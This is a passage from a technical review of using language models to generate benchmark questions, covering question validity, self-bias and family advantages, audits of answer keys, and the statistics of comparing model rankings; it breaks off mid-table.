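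Early prompts produced valid questions only 37.5% of the time for CondaQA and 25% for DROP. The researchers then had the model write eight questions for each passage, and used more model calls to pick one that met the requirements. In the end, 72.8% of the CondaQA questions and 88.7% of the DROP questions were valid. The final DROP prompt had produced 16 valid questions out of 16 in a trial, but a trial that small is weak evidence. By the Wilson formula, a perfect result on 16 items is compatible with a true rate as low as 81%.

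One of the researchers made these judgements. Outside specialists were stricter on a separate sample of 31 generated CondaQA questions, accepting 20 where the researcher accepted 24. But they accepted only 18 of the 31 human-written questions shown alongside these.

To compare difficulty, Gill and colleagues gave both versions to five models. The DROP scores measure how far the words of the reply overlap with those of the key:

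| Model | CondaQA, human | CondaQA, generated | DROP, human | DROP, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81.0 | 81.4 | 50.5 | 74.6 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 76.7 | 79.7 | 59.3 | 81.8 |
| o3-mini | 72.4 | 83.1 | 74.3 | 90.9 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 70.7 | 76.3 | 57.9 | 75.8 |
| GPT-4o | 69.8 | 84.1 | 61.7 | 84.8 |

Every model scored higher on the generated questions than on the originals, by an average of 7 points on CondaQA and 21 on DROP. On CondaQA, GPT-4o moved from last place to first, and Spearman's correlation between the two rankings was −0.3. On DROP, the ranking stayed the same despite the larger increase in scores. Easier questions don't necessarily change a ranking if they raise every model's score by a similar amount.

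The CondaQA reversal is uncertain because most of the models are only a few points apart. The original scores are consistent with a sample of 116 questions, which would give each score a standard error of about 4 points. GPT-4o's 14-point gain is harder to explain by chance.

The generated questions may be easier partly because of how they were selected. The researchers kept a question only if at least two of three people gave the same answer, and people, like models, disagree more about hard questions. The researchers also suspect that their step-by-step prompts made the questions more valid but easier. *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?* (2025) found a similar gap on tests for systems that look up documents before answering, and suggests that generated questions may be simpler and share more words with the source.

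Telling the generator to write harder questions doesn't reliably make them harder. In *Toward Trustworthy Difficulty Assessments* (2025), GPT-4o wrote 385 programming problems that were supposed to be hard, then rated 384 of them as medium. Whether the problems were too easy or the ratings were wrong, a generator's own difficulty labels can't replace measuring how many of the tested models get each question right.

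### When added detail gives away the answer

Adding names and conditions makes a question self-contained, but it can also make the answer easier to guess. The questions in Majurski and Matuszek's study were mostly longer than the human-written ones. The generators that wrote the longest questions tended to produce tests on which models scored higher than on the human versions. Answer length had no such effect.

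GPT-4.1 mini, on whose test nearly every model scored close to 100%, was the extreme case. One of its questions asks how the "widespread accessibility and overuse of antibiotics, particularly in livestock" contributes to the faster development of resistance, and what this means for global health. The four options, shortened, are:

- A: Overuse favours resistant strains, which leads to failed treatments and more resistant infections.
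- B: Limited use in livestock reduces mutations and so reduces the risk.
- C: Access to antibiotics restricts gene exchange and prevents resistance.
- D: Only overuse in humans causes resistance, and use in livestock has no significant effect.

The question already states that overuse in livestock speeds up resistance. C and D contradict this, and B is about limited use, so a careful reader can choose A without knowing anything about bacteria.

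Majurski and Matuszek instead suggest that extra detail helps the candidate recall the answer because it resembles text the candidate saw in training. Both effects may be real, and they need different fixes. Better wrong options would fix the antibiotics item, but not an open question that contains too many cues. The length problem was even worse for open questions.

The evidence that length itself makes questions easier is only a rough trend across 13 generators, which also chose different facts to ask about. The study did not test shortened versions of the same questions. In CondaQA, the human-written questions were significantly longer than the generated ones and still harder. A question's difficulty probably depends more on what the extra words reveal than on how many there are.

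The question of which part of a timber is stabilised by large PEG molecules shows the difference between necessary detail and a hint. It names the wood and the treatment, which an expert needs to identify the subject. Adding that these molecules are too big to penetrate the sound core would rule out the main wrong answer. A simple way to find hints is to delete each clause in turn. If the question still has only one right answer, the deleted clause was probably a hint.

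### Does the strongest model write the best test?

Zheng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *BenchBench*, compared models as test writers. Their generators wrote 16,669 items on computer science, mathematics, medicine and reasoning about other people's mental states. After automatic checks for ambiguity, wrong keys and broken formats, 14,893 remained. A panel of at least ten models answered them, and the researchers calculated discrimination for the items that a program could mark. Six generators wrote tests in every field:

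| Generator | Items removed (%) | Average discrimination of the rest |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 3.5 | 0.301 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.0 | 0.205 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 7.8 | 0.213 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.9 | 0.241 |
| Doubao Seed 1.6 Flash | 12.6 | 0.209 |
| Qwen3-Next 80B | 14.1 | 0.189 |

The correlation between the two columns is about −0.62. Zheng and colleagues conclude that many tests look hard because their items are invalid or ambiguous. This is plausible, since a faulty item adds noise, but there are only six generators, and the correlation shrinks to −0.15 without GPT-5 mini.

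They also compared how well models answered questions with how well they wrote them, and found a Spearman correlation of about 0.37. At most eight models did both, so the true relationship could be anywhere from close to zero to very strong. The result means that a high exam score is weak evidence of skill at writing exams, but it doesn't show that a strong model is a bad choice of generator.

The best generator also depended on the field. Qwen3-Next came last overall, but its Chinese-language computer science items had the highest discrimination of the six generators, at 0.43. In English-language computer science, where two more generators took part, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had 9.6% of its items removed and ranked fifth of eight for discrimination.

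Asking for harder questions meant discarding more of them. The filters removed 4% of the items that generators had labelled as the easiest and 20% of those labelled as the hardest. Generators probably make more mistakes when they attempt hard questions, and the filters probably also wrongly reject some hard questions that have nothing wrong with them.

A small trial is therefore a better guide to choosing a generator than a published ranking. Someone building a test could have three or four generators write 100 items each from the same documents, check the items by hand, and run them on models similar to the ones they plan to test. This similarity matters because an item that distinguishes between large models may be far too hard for small ones.

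### How far to trust human reviewers

People reviewing the same items often disagree about which are faulty. For *BenchBench*, two people checked 146 items for fatal flaws and agreed on 97.3% of them, but almost all the agreement was about items that neither found faulty. Between them, they flagged five items, and the figures imply that only one of the five was flagged by both. Krippendorff's α, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.32, where 1 is perfect agreement. If the reviewers missed faults independently, there were probably others that neither noticed.

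Disagreement was more visible among experts at Argonne National Laboratory who reviewed multiple-choice questions for a science test. *EAIRA* (Cappello, Madireddy and colleagues, 2025) reports that reviewers agreed on whether to accept a question in only 61% of the 144 cases with more than one review. They had to judge difficulty and relevance as well as correctness, which leaves more room for disagreement than checking only the key.

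The same team had Mistral Large 2 score the questions on eight criteria, and trained a model on these scores to predict whether the experts would accept a question. The trained model was right 72% of the time, which is higher than the human agreement. But the experts had accepted 254 of 317 questions, or 80%, and on that mix a program that accepted every question would have been right more often.

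Expert approval also did not make the questions useful for testing small models. Llama 3 8B scored 20% on the accepted questions, no better than guessing among their five options, and Llama 3 70B scored 26%. The question writers could test their questions on models like Llama 3 before submitting them, to make sure they were hard enough. Selecting questions that a small model fails may be a good way to challenge larger models, but it makes small models hard to tell apart.

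### What automated audits find

Models that review questions can favor polished writing. In *CHIMERA* (2026), two models ranked generated mathematics and physics problems above human-written ones from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard expert test, for clarity, soundness and depth of reasoning. This ranking reflects the models' preferences and doesn't establish whether the answer keys are correct.

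Audits that look for specific faults have a better record. Wang and colleagues had an agent based on Claude Opus 4.7 inspect 34,285 tasks from 168 published benchmarks. It reported major faults, meaning ones that make a task unsolvable, in 25.7% of the tasks. The rate was 13.2% in mathematics and 41.5% in medicine. People who checked 56 of these reports judged 73% entirely right and 91% at least partly right. The true rate of major faults is therefore probably lower than 25.7%, unless the agent also missed many.

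The audit tool, running on the older Opus 4.6, found only 14 of the 21 issues that the maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2, a test of command-line work, had independently fixed. Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Benchmarks?*, got similar results with a different tool. Five models together found 83.3% of the issues that experts had identified in 50 bioinformatics tasks, for less than $15. On another benchmark, their tool found 12 faults that several rounds of expert review had missed, and the benchmark's creators confirmed all 12. In one, the instructions named a different data file from the one the reference solution used.

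Most of this evidence comes from tasks that involve running code, where an auditor can compare instructions, solutions and grading scripts. An exam item gives an auditor less to compare, but a generated one still has a question, an answer key, a justification and a source passage that should all agree. An auditor that finds a contradiction can cite it, and a person can quickly check the citation.

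The audit software can also fail. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *Auditing the Audit*, found that some of their changes to test questions never reached the program that scored the answers, so the models appeared unaffected by them. A good precaution is to plant errors by swapping the keys of 30 sound items before an audit, then count how many the auditor reports. This gives an estimate of the share of real errors it will find.

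Evaluators can then use this estimate to correct the audit's count. Suppose an auditor flags 80 of the 1,000 real items, a person confirms that 58 of them are faulty, and the auditor finds 20 of the 30 planted errors. The test then probably contains about 58 / (20/30) = 87 faulty items, 29 of which the audit missed. Planted errors are often easier to spot than real ones, so the audit probably missed more than 29.

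## Advantages for models related to the question writer

When an answer key is wrong, a model that makes the same mistake is marked correct. The generator is the model most likely to repeat its own mistake. Related models, such as smaller ones from the same developer or ones trained on the generator's output, may be the next most likely. The benchmark can therefore give some models an advantage even if the generator is not tested.

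### Measuring self-bias

Self-bias is the extra score a model gets on a test it wrote itself. A high raw score is not enough to show it, because the test may simply be easy. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SILENCER*, therefore divide a model's score by the average score of a group of reference models on the same test:

relative score = model's score / average score of the reference models

self-bias = relative score on its own test − relative score on a human-written test

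Suppose a model scores 66% on a human-written test where the reference models average 60%, so its relative score is 1.10. On a test it wrote itself, it scores 84% and the reference models average 70%, so its relative score is 1.20. Its self-bias is the difference, 0.10. Its score is 18 points higher on its own test, but a relative score of 1.10 would have given it 77% there, so only seven of those points are self-bias.

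The team, which also built BenchMaker, had seven models use that system to write tests and then take each other's tests. The human-written tests were MATH, a set of competition problems, and MMLU-Pro, which represented language understanding. Average self-bias was 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding. If the reference models average 70%, these biases equal about seven percentage points in mathematics and four in language understanding, enough to reverse the order of two models with close scores.

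These figures depend on the models not having seen the human-written questions in training. Some models probably had, because they did relatively worse on almost every generated test than on the human one. A statistical check flagged two of the seven models on MATH and four on MMLU-Pro. Having seen the human questions makes a model's self-bias look smaller than it is. But the check compares scores on human and generated tests, so it might also flag a model that did badly on generated tests for some other reason.

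Easy tests also distort the measure. If the reference models average 90%, no relative score can exceed 1.11, so a model with a relative score of 1.20 on the human-written test would show negative self-bias even if it answered every question on the easy test correctly.

### Why a model does better on its own test

Yuan and colleagues measured three possible sources of self-bias separately. They tested style by having each model reword human-written questions while keeping the answer keys the same. They tested choice of topics by having OpenAI's o3-mini, in place of human annotators, reword each model's questions and supply new keys. They tested wrong keys by having each model supply the keys to human-written questions.

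| Source | Mathematics | Share | Language understanding | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong keys | 0.0921 | 67% | 0.0545 | 80% |
| Choice of topics | 0.0247 | 18% | 0.0077 | 11% |
| Style | 0.0205 | 15% | 0.0061 | 9% |
| Sum of the three | 0.1373 | | 0.0683 | |
| Self-bias measured directly | 0.1032 | | 0.0575 | |

The percentages are shares of the sources' summed effects, which are larger than the self-bias itself, so either the sources overlap or the experiments overestimated some of them. For instance, a model may make more mistakes on human-written questions than on questions it chose to write. Wrong answer keys are still clearly the largest source.

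Suppose a generator marks a wrong answer as correct on 10% of its items and gives the same wrong answer on 80% of those items when it takes the test. It gains eight percentage points from these errors, while a better model that answers those items correctly gains none.

The advantage does not even require a consistent mistake. Suppose a question has two possible answers. Model A gives the first with probability 0.7 and the second with 0.3, and model B gives them with 0.4 and 0.6. If A writes the key and later answers the question afresh, the two match with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58. For B the figure is 0.52. If one model writes the key and the other answers, they match with probability 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.46. Yuan and colleagues prove that, averaged over the models, self-written keys can never give the lower score. For two models the difference is

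½ · Σ (p_A − p_B)²

where the sum runs over the possible answers and p_A and p_B are the two models' probabilities for each. Here it is 0.09, the gap between the average of 0.55 and 0.46. The formula doesn't depend on which answer is right. It also gives a difference of zero when the two models have identical probabilities, so a very close relative of the generator would do about as well on its keys as the generator does.

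Wrong keys may not be the main source of the advantage in tests written from documents. BenchMaker uses no source documents, so a model's key and its later answer both come from memory. In mathematics, o3-mini judged about 12% of the original keys to be wrong. A model that misreads a passage when writing a question is less likely to repeat the mistake when it answers without the passage. Majurski and Matuszek's sample of 120 document-based items contained at most four wrong keys. The 67% and 80% figures are more relevant to tests like the one Claude wrote from keywords for Sharma and colleagues.

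### Mixing tests from several generators

*SILENCER* is also the name of a procedure for reducing self-bias. It has four parts:

- **Pooled topics.** Each generator lists topics and other features that questions could have. Every generator then sees all the lists and merges them into one before writing.
- **Cross-paraphrasing.** A randomly chosen generator rewords each question.
- **Key correction.** All the generators answer each question and explain their reasoning. The model that wrote the question compares the answers and settles on a key.
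- **Weighted mixing.** The final test draws more items from generators whose tests agree with the rest.

The weights start equal. A program calculates each model's weighted average score across the tests, then correlates the scores on each test with those averages. It sets negative correlations to almost zero and scales them all to add up to 1, which gives the new weights. For example, if three tests have correlations of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, their weights are 0.45, 0.40 and 0.15. The program repeats the process with the new weights until they settle.

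The next table shows the effect of adding these steps to BenchMaker, with a larger pool of reference models than before. The correlations are Pearson correlations with the human-written test.

| Version | Mathematics: self-bias | Correlation | Language: self-bias | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BenchMaker alone | 0.121 | 0.79 | 0.080 | 0.68 |
| With the first three steps | 0.100 | 0.84 | 0.052 | 0.71 |
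| With equal mixing added | 0.022 | 0.92 | 0.008 | 0.80 |
| With weighted mixing instead | 0.014 | 0.94 | 0.001 | 0.83 |

Across three subjects and two ways of generating tests, the full procedure raised the average correlation from 0.655 to 0.833.

Most of the drop in self-bias comes from mixing questions from different generators, and much of that effect is dilution. If three generators contribute equally, each writes a third of the test, so a self-bias of 0.100 should fall to about 0.033. Yuan and colleagues measured 0.031. With seven generators, it should fall to about 0.014, and they measured 0.008.

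Weighting the generators adds little when there are few of them. It raised the correlation from 0.909 to 0.912 with three generators and from 0.937 to 0.955 with seven, so someone with three can mix them equally. Key correction is useful, but the keys still need checking, since it raised their accuracy only from 87.7% to 89.2%.

Weighting also depends on the generators making different mistakes. If most of them share a mistake, it becomes part of the average that the program treats as correct, and a generator that doesn't make it gets less weight. The seven models were not very independent, since three (Qwen-Plus, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-32B) belong to the Qwen family and two are versions of GPT-4o.

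Models from different developers also share mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models' answers to MMLU. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, against 33% for random choices. In a second set of 349 models, those that shared a developer or a basic architecture agreed more. More accurate models also agreed more, whoever had made them. Some of this agreement is probably not error, because some answers in MMLU's key are wrong and two strong models may both have given the right one. Even so, a mixture of strong generators is likely to keep some shared mistakes that no weighting can remove.

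### When the generator also grades

In open-ended tests, the generator sometimes grades the answers too. Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, studied this through translation. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each wrote 200 texts in each of four languages that models know less well: Bemba, Kurdish, Aymara and Luo. All three models translated every text into English, and the writer of the texts graded the translations. These are the average ranks, where lower is better:

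| Translator | Gemini's test | GPT-4.1's test | Claude's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.22 | 1.51 | 1.46 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.53 | 1.22 | 1.51 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.56 | 1.78 | 1.12 |

Each model came first on its own test. Xu and colleagues define self-bias as a model's rank on its own test minus its average rank on the other two, so a negative value means the model ranks better on its own test. Claude's self-bias is 1.12 − 1.67 = −0.55. This measure uses the other two models' tests as the reference for a model's true rank, but those models may have biases of their own.

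When an independent translation metric graded the translations, Claude's self-bias shrank to −0.09 and Gemini's from −0.26 to −0.12, but GPT-4.1's only from −0.29 to −0.24. Grading therefore explains most of Claude's advantage but little of GPT-4.1's. Part of the remaining advantage came from poorly written texts. About 22% of Gemini's texts in Aymara and Bemba got stuck repeating the same words, and Gemini was somewhat better than its rivals at removing its own repetitions when translating.

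Most knowledge tests are in English, where self-bias was usually smaller. When the models wrote English texts for translation into Bemba or Aymara, self-bias never exceeded 0.15 in either direction. In a separate experiment with open-ended chat prompts in English, self-bias was close to zero for Gemini and Claude. But for GPT-4.1 it was −0.21, almost the same as its −0.22 in Bemba, so writing in English does not guarantee a fair test.

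### Candidates from the generator's family

The same study includes a small comparison in which the question writers were not among the models tested. Gemini, GPT-4.1 and Claude each tested three open models in Bemba, and all three tests ranked Gemma 3 27B first, Mistral Large second and Qwen3 32B third. Google makes both Gemma and Gemini, but Gemma's average rank was about the same on Gemini's test (1.13) as on GPT-4.1's (1.11) and Claude's (1.16). These results show no sign of a family advantage, although Gemma was so far ahead that it had little room to gain.

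Zheng and colleagues compared models as test writers and found that sharing a family with the writer mostly had a modest effect on a model's score. On English-language computer science items, GPT models scored 2.6 points higher on their own family's items than on other items, and Gemini models scored 1.8 points higher. Qwen3 models scored 3.1 points lower on their own family's items, and Claude models scored 9.1 points lower.

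Differences in item difficulty explain part of this. The whole panel scored roughly four points lower on Qwen3's items than on the others, and adjusting for that turns the Qwen3 deficit into an advantage of about one point. Claude's items were about three points harder than the rest, which still leaves about six points of Claude's deficit unexplained.

Testing only one model can't show whether it scored higher because it is related to the question writer or because the questions were easier. In *Beyond Reactivity* (2025), GPT-5 scored 0.95 and 0.88 out of 1 at finding relevant information in data that two GPT models had generated, but only 0.56 on data from Claude Sonnet 4. The gap could reflect a large family advantage, or Claude's data may have been harder, and no other model was tested on the same data to check. *Sci2Pol* (2025), a test of writing policy briefs from research, included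 models from both question writers' families. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 both scored 10 to 12 points lower on prompts from DeepSeek-R1 than on prompts from OpenAI's o3, so the DeepSeek prompts were harder even for a DeepSeek model.

Averages over many families can also hide large effects. In *DynamicMCPBench* (2026), a test of AI agents, models averaged only 0.5 points better on tasks written by their own model family. But GLM-5.1 scored 71.9 on its family's tasks and 46.4 on the rest, while Claude Haiku 4.5 did 18.5 points worse on its own family's tasks. Without its family's tasks, GLM-5.1 fell from a clear second place to level with the third-place model.

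Small tests will miss most advantages of this kind. *SemVerBench* (2026), a test on software version rules, found no significant advantage for any model family, although GPT-4.1 scored 10 points higher on the 60 items written by its own family than on 120 items written by other models. With so few items and accuracy near 80%, the standard error of such a difference is about six points, so only a gap of more than 12 points would be significant.

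### Small models trained on the generator's output

Distillation means training a smaller model, the student, to imitate a larger one, the teacher. If the teacher also writes the test, the student may have learned the teacher's mistakes and habits of wording. Wording could matter a good deal for completion items, where a student of Claude might rank an odd key such as "explainable methods" higher than other models do, without knowing more about the subject.

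Students can pick up their teachers' mistakes. In *ErrOPD*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained teachers to end a list one item early about 20% of the time. Students trained directly on the teachers' outputs made the mistake about as often. In another common method, the student writes its own answers and the teacher scores every token. With the usual scoring, students picked up almost none of the error during the main training run, though some did in longer runs. The distillation method therefore matters as well as the choice of teacher. However, these were mistakes in formatting and database queries, and false beliefs about facts may spread differently.

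The closest evidence on shared factual mistakes comes from Kim and colleagues, who graded models on MMLU using another model's answers as the key. This raised the scores of models weaker than the one that supplied the key, especially some from the same developer. It also lowered the scores of stronger models, which lost marks for correct answers where the key was wrong. These effects would be much smaller on a generated test with only a few wrong answers in its key.

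More is known about favouritism in grading. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained copies of small base models, each on 30,000 answers from GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash or Llama 3.3 70B. These three teachers then judged pairs of students. For each student, they calculated the percentage by which the win rate from its own teacher exceeded the average of the win rates from both judges. If GPT-4o gives its student a win rate of 60% and Gemini gives the same student 40%, the average is 50%, and 60% is 20% above it. The leakage score for a pair of judges is the average of this percentage over their two students.

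With Mistral 7B as the student, the leakage score for GPT-4o and Gemini was 23.6%. It fell to 8.9% when the judges were other models from the teachers' series, and to 2.8% when they were more distantly related models. Between GPT-4o and Llama it was close to zero. The judges favoured the smallest students most, which is a concern for tests of small models. But the effect was weakest on questions with definite answers, such as mathematics. Rewriting the students' answers to remove their style also roughly halved the effect for GPT-4o and Gemini.

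Not every judge favours models from its own family. *Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025) used human ratings to allow for differences in quality, and found that GPT and Claude judges still overrated their own families, while Llama and Mistral judges did not. Among 20 judges in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026), eight favoured their own answers and nine marked them down. A matcher has less room for such preferences, but choosing one from outside the candidates' families is still sensible.

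None of these experiments tested student models on a closed-book exam written by their teacher. A direct test would train two copies of one base model, one on generator A's outputs and the other on generator B's, then test both copies on exams written by A and by B. If each copy did relatively better on its own teacher's exam, distillation would be the likely cause, since the copies would otherwise be the same.

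Release dates can sometimes rule out training on the question writer's output. The Llama 2 and OLMo 2 models in Sharma and colleagues' study came out before Claude Sonnet 4, so they cannot have learned from its output, although they may have been trained on many of the same texts.

### A check with generators from unrelated families

The simplest protection is a generator unrelated to any candidate. When the candidates come from too many families for that, three or more unrelated generators can write tests from the same documents with the same instructions. A candidate's advantage on its relative's test is then

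advantage = (c_rel − c_other) − (m_rel − m_other)

Here c_rel is the candidate's score on the test written by the related model, and c_other is its average score on the other tests. m_rel and m_other are the same scores averaged over all candidates. Subtracting m_rel − m_other removes the effect of one test being easier or harder than the others.

*Toward Agentic Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Enterprise Retail Workflows over Heterogeneous Data Sources* (2026) tested how well models look up company data, using 560 questions each from Qwen3.6-Max, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemma 4 31B, which Google makes along with Gemini, scored 53.6% on Gemini's questions and averaged 47.9% on the others, a difference of 5.7 points. But the average for all models was also 2.7 points higher on Gemini's questions, so Gemma's advantage was 3.0 points. Chance could easily produce that with 560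 questions, and the paper's regression found no significant advantage for any model family. A test with three question writers would need roughly 750 questions from each to detect a true advantage of five points about four times in five, for a model with accuracy near 80%.

Models from different developers may be related. Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between a Google model and one from the company Writer, but found that the two gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the MMLU questions that both got wrong. A tester can look for undisclosed links by giving the generators and candidates human-written questions with reliable answer keys and counting how often each pair makes the same mistake.

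If a candidate has an advantage on a test written by a related model, correcting the wrong answer keys by hand will help identify the cause. If the advantage disappears, it came from mistakes the two models share. If it remains, it more likely comes from the topics or wording, and the fairest way to compare two candidates with close scores is to use only items from generators related to neither.

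## Comparing model rankings with those from human-written tests

Wrong answer keys, easy questions and family advantages do the most harm when they change how the models rank. To check for this, researchers give the same models a generated test and a human-written one, then compare the rankings. The published correlations range from below zero to 1.00. Some of this variation reflects the quality of the tests, but much of it comes from how the researchers made the comparison.

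### What the comparisons found

Majurski and Matuszek took 100 passages from each of their twelve existing question sets and had 13 generators write new questions about them. Thirteen models then answered both the old and the new questions. For some of the generators, the table gives Spearman's correlation between the models' rankings on the old and new questions, based on each model's average score over the twelve sets.

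| Generator | Multiple choice | Open questions |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture of five generators | 0.91 | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.92 | 0.68 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.89 | 0.48 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.80 | 0.43 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.75 | 0.46 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.43 | 0.61 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.25 | 0.42 |

In multiple choice, the mixture did better than 12 of the 13 generators did alone. That makes mixing a sensible default, since nobody could have known beforehand that Llama 4 Maverick would do best, or that Llama 3.1 8B would beat GPT-4.1. With open questions, the mixture's rank agreement was only 0.61. Ten of the 13 generators had lower rank agreement with open questions than with multiple choice, and the three exceptions were all small models, yet Majurski and Matuszek write that none of their findings depend on the question format.

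In that experiment, the human-written and generated questions came from the same passages, which should make the model rankings more similar. The same team's textbook-based replication of MMLU-Pro is closer to building a knowledge test in practice, because its questions cover the same subjects as the original but not the same topics. The Spearman correlation between the two rankings was 0.83.

*YourBench* compared eight models' scores on generated and original tests in seven MMLU subjects. Averaged over the subjects, the scores put the models in the same order on both sets of tests (ρ = 1.00). Across the 56 separate scores, one for each model in each subject, ρ was only 0.30.

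The published version of the paper makes a much larger comparison, using MMLU-Pro as the human-written test and 86 models of 400 million to 405 billion parameters. The Pearson correlations were between 0.91 and 0.99. The tests also seem to be longer. The project's page, Hugging Face's *Your Bench*, lists reproduction sets for four subjects with about 800 to 1,800 rows each, whereas the original astronomy scores are consistent with a test of 71 questions. This is better evidence than a perfect ranking of eight models, but the largest model has about 1,000 times as many parameters as the smallest, which makes a high correlation much easier to get.

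Yuan and colleagues report that BenchMaker reached a Pearson correlation of 0.969 with MMLU-Pro across 21 models. Of the 80 items they checked by hand, three had wrong keys and three had no correct option, so a moderate error rate evidently need not spoil a ranking. However, when the same team used BenchMaker with different candidates in its experiments on self-bias, the correlation with MMLU-Pro was 0.68. A generator's agreement with human-written tests can therefore vary, and a builder can't rely on a single published figure.

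The rankings differ most for retrieval systems, in which a program searches a document collection for relevant chunks and a language model answers from them. *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?* covers four collections, two of them public and two from the software company Pegasystems. Each had about 100 human-written questions and 100 from GPT-4o.

One experiment varied only the retrieval settings. The system retrieved up to one, five or ten chunks, or always retrieved ten, however poor the match. The two sets of questions mostly ranked these four settings alike. Kendall's τ averaged 0.84 when the scorer counted word sequences shared with the reference answer, and 0.67 when it compared embeddings. When a second experiment varied only the answering model, the two rankings of the five models differed substantially, and several correlations were negative.

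The result for answering models is more relevant to a knowledge test, although these systems worked open-book. The researchers suspect that the generated questions were simpler and more specific, and that their style may have favored GPT-4o, which wrote them and was also one of the five models. Gill and colleagues saw a similar change in ranking when GPT-4o went from last to first on generated questions about negation.

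The good result for retrieval settings is weaker evidence than it seems. Four settings make only six pairs, so a τ of 0.67 means that one pair was ranked in a different order, and two random orders would agree at least that well one time in six. The settings were also easy to rank, because retrieving more text usually helped with both sets of questions.

### Why averages agree better than single subjects

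The two figures from *YourBench*, 1.00 and 0.30, come from the same scores. An invented example with three models and two subjects shows how that can happen:

| Model | Subject A, human | Subject A, generated | Subject B, human | Subject B, generated | Average, human | Average, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 50 | 60 | 80 | 75 | 65 |
| 2 | 80 | 45 | 50 | 75 | 65 | 60 |
| 3 | 70 | 40 | 40 | 70 | 55 | 55 |

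The models come in the same order on every test, so ρ is 1 within each subject and for the averages. Across all six pairs of scores, though, ρ is −0.54, because the generated questions are harder than the human ones in subject A and easier in subject B. The recreated MMLU subjects had similar shifts, for example in social science and virology. The 0.30 therefore reflects changes in difficulty as well as ranking, and probably makes the generated tests look worse than they are. Majurski and Matuszek's Pearson correlation of 0.74 has the same problem, because they calculated it from separate scores for each model on each question set.

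A correlation within each subject would be more useful than either of the *YourBench* figures. For the five astronomy scores shown at the start, ρ was 0.70.

Averages also agree better for a reason that has nothing to do with difficulty. A model's score in one subject depends on its general ability, on how well it happens to know that subject, and on luck with the particular questions. Luck tends to cancel over several subjects, and so do a model's strengths and weaknesses in individual fields. Suppose two tests share nothing but general ability, and everything else varies independently. If their correlation in a single subject is r, their correlation after averaging over k subjects is

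r_k = k·r / (1 + (k − 1)·r)

With r = 0.60 and seven subjects, this gives 4.2/4.6 = 0.91. Mediocre agreement in each subject can therefore become high agreement between the averages, even though the questions are no better.

Someone who builds a test for one field should expect something closer to the 0.60 than to the 0.91. Averaging over many subjects also hides how well a model does in a single field, which is what a domain test is meant to measure. If a small model does very well on questions about conserving timber and poorly on everything else, its average will barely reflect that strength.

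### Noise from few questions

The score on a test with a limited number of items is only an estimate of how the model would do on all similar items. Its standard error is

√( p(1 − p)/n )

where p is the accuracy and n is the number of items. At 60% accuracy on 200 items, the standard error is 3.5 points, and the 95% interval is about plus or minus 7 points. Narrowing it to plus or minus 3 points takes about 1,000 items.

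Two models can be closer than this and still be distinguishable, because they answer the same items. Hard items are hard for both, and only the items that one model gets right and the other gets wrong affect the gap. Suppose model A alone is right on 34 of the 200 items and model B alone on 20. A leads by 14 items, or 7 points, and the standard error of the lead is

√( 34 + 20 − 14²/200 ) / 200 = 3.6 points

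The 95% interval for the lead runs from just below 0 to 14 points, so even a 7-point lead on this test could be chance. Treating the two scores as independent rather than paired would widen the interval to plus or minus 10 points. Calculations like this are rare, and only 16% of the 445 benchmarks reviewed for *Measuring what Matters* came with statistical tests of their comparisons.

These formulas assume that the items are independent, which generated items often aren't. *YourBench* and Majurski and Matuszek both generate several questions from one chunk of text, and a model that knows the chunk's topic may get them all right. *Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks* (2024) found that models' results on different items are correlated, partly because the items are similar in meaning, and that allowing for this can change rankings on major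 benchmarks. If 200 items come from 40 chunks, five from each, and results within a chunk have a correlation of 0.1, the items carry as much information as 200/(1 + 4 × 0.1) = 143 independent ones, which widens the interval for a single score from 7 points to 8.

In *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?*, Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta (2025) drew small samples from large benchmarks and checked how often a sample put two models in the same order as the full benchmark did. They counted two models as reliably ordered if at least 80% of samples got the order right. In one trial, they compared 32 chat models with 8 billion parameters each, most of which scored between 27% and 40% on MMLU-Pro. Samples of 25 items could reliably order only models at least five points apart, and 51% of the pairs were closer than that. With 1,000 items, the minimum gap was usually two points, and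 21% of the pairs were still too close to order reliably.

Those samples were drawn from the benchmark itself. A generated test has entirely different questions, so it will usually agree less with the human-written test than a sample of the same size does. Some of that difference comes from the change of questions rather than from faults in the generator.

### Noise from few models

The number of models limits the precision of the correlation itself, however many items they answer. Fisher's method gives an interval. It converts the correlation r to

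z = ½ · ln( (1 + r)/(1 − r) )

which has a standard error of about 1/√(m − 3), where m is the number of models. The 95% interval for z is z ± 1.96/√(m − 3), and converting both ends back with r = (e^{2z} − 1)/(e^{2z} + 1) gives the interval for the correlation.

For Majurski and Matuszek's mixture, the correlation before rounding was 0.907, which gives z = 1.51. With 13 models, the standard error is 1/√10 = 0.32, so z lies between 0.89 and 2.13 and the correlation between 0.71 and 0.97. The table has the intervals for two other correlations at several numbers of models:

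| Number of models | Interval for r = 0.9 | Interval for r = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
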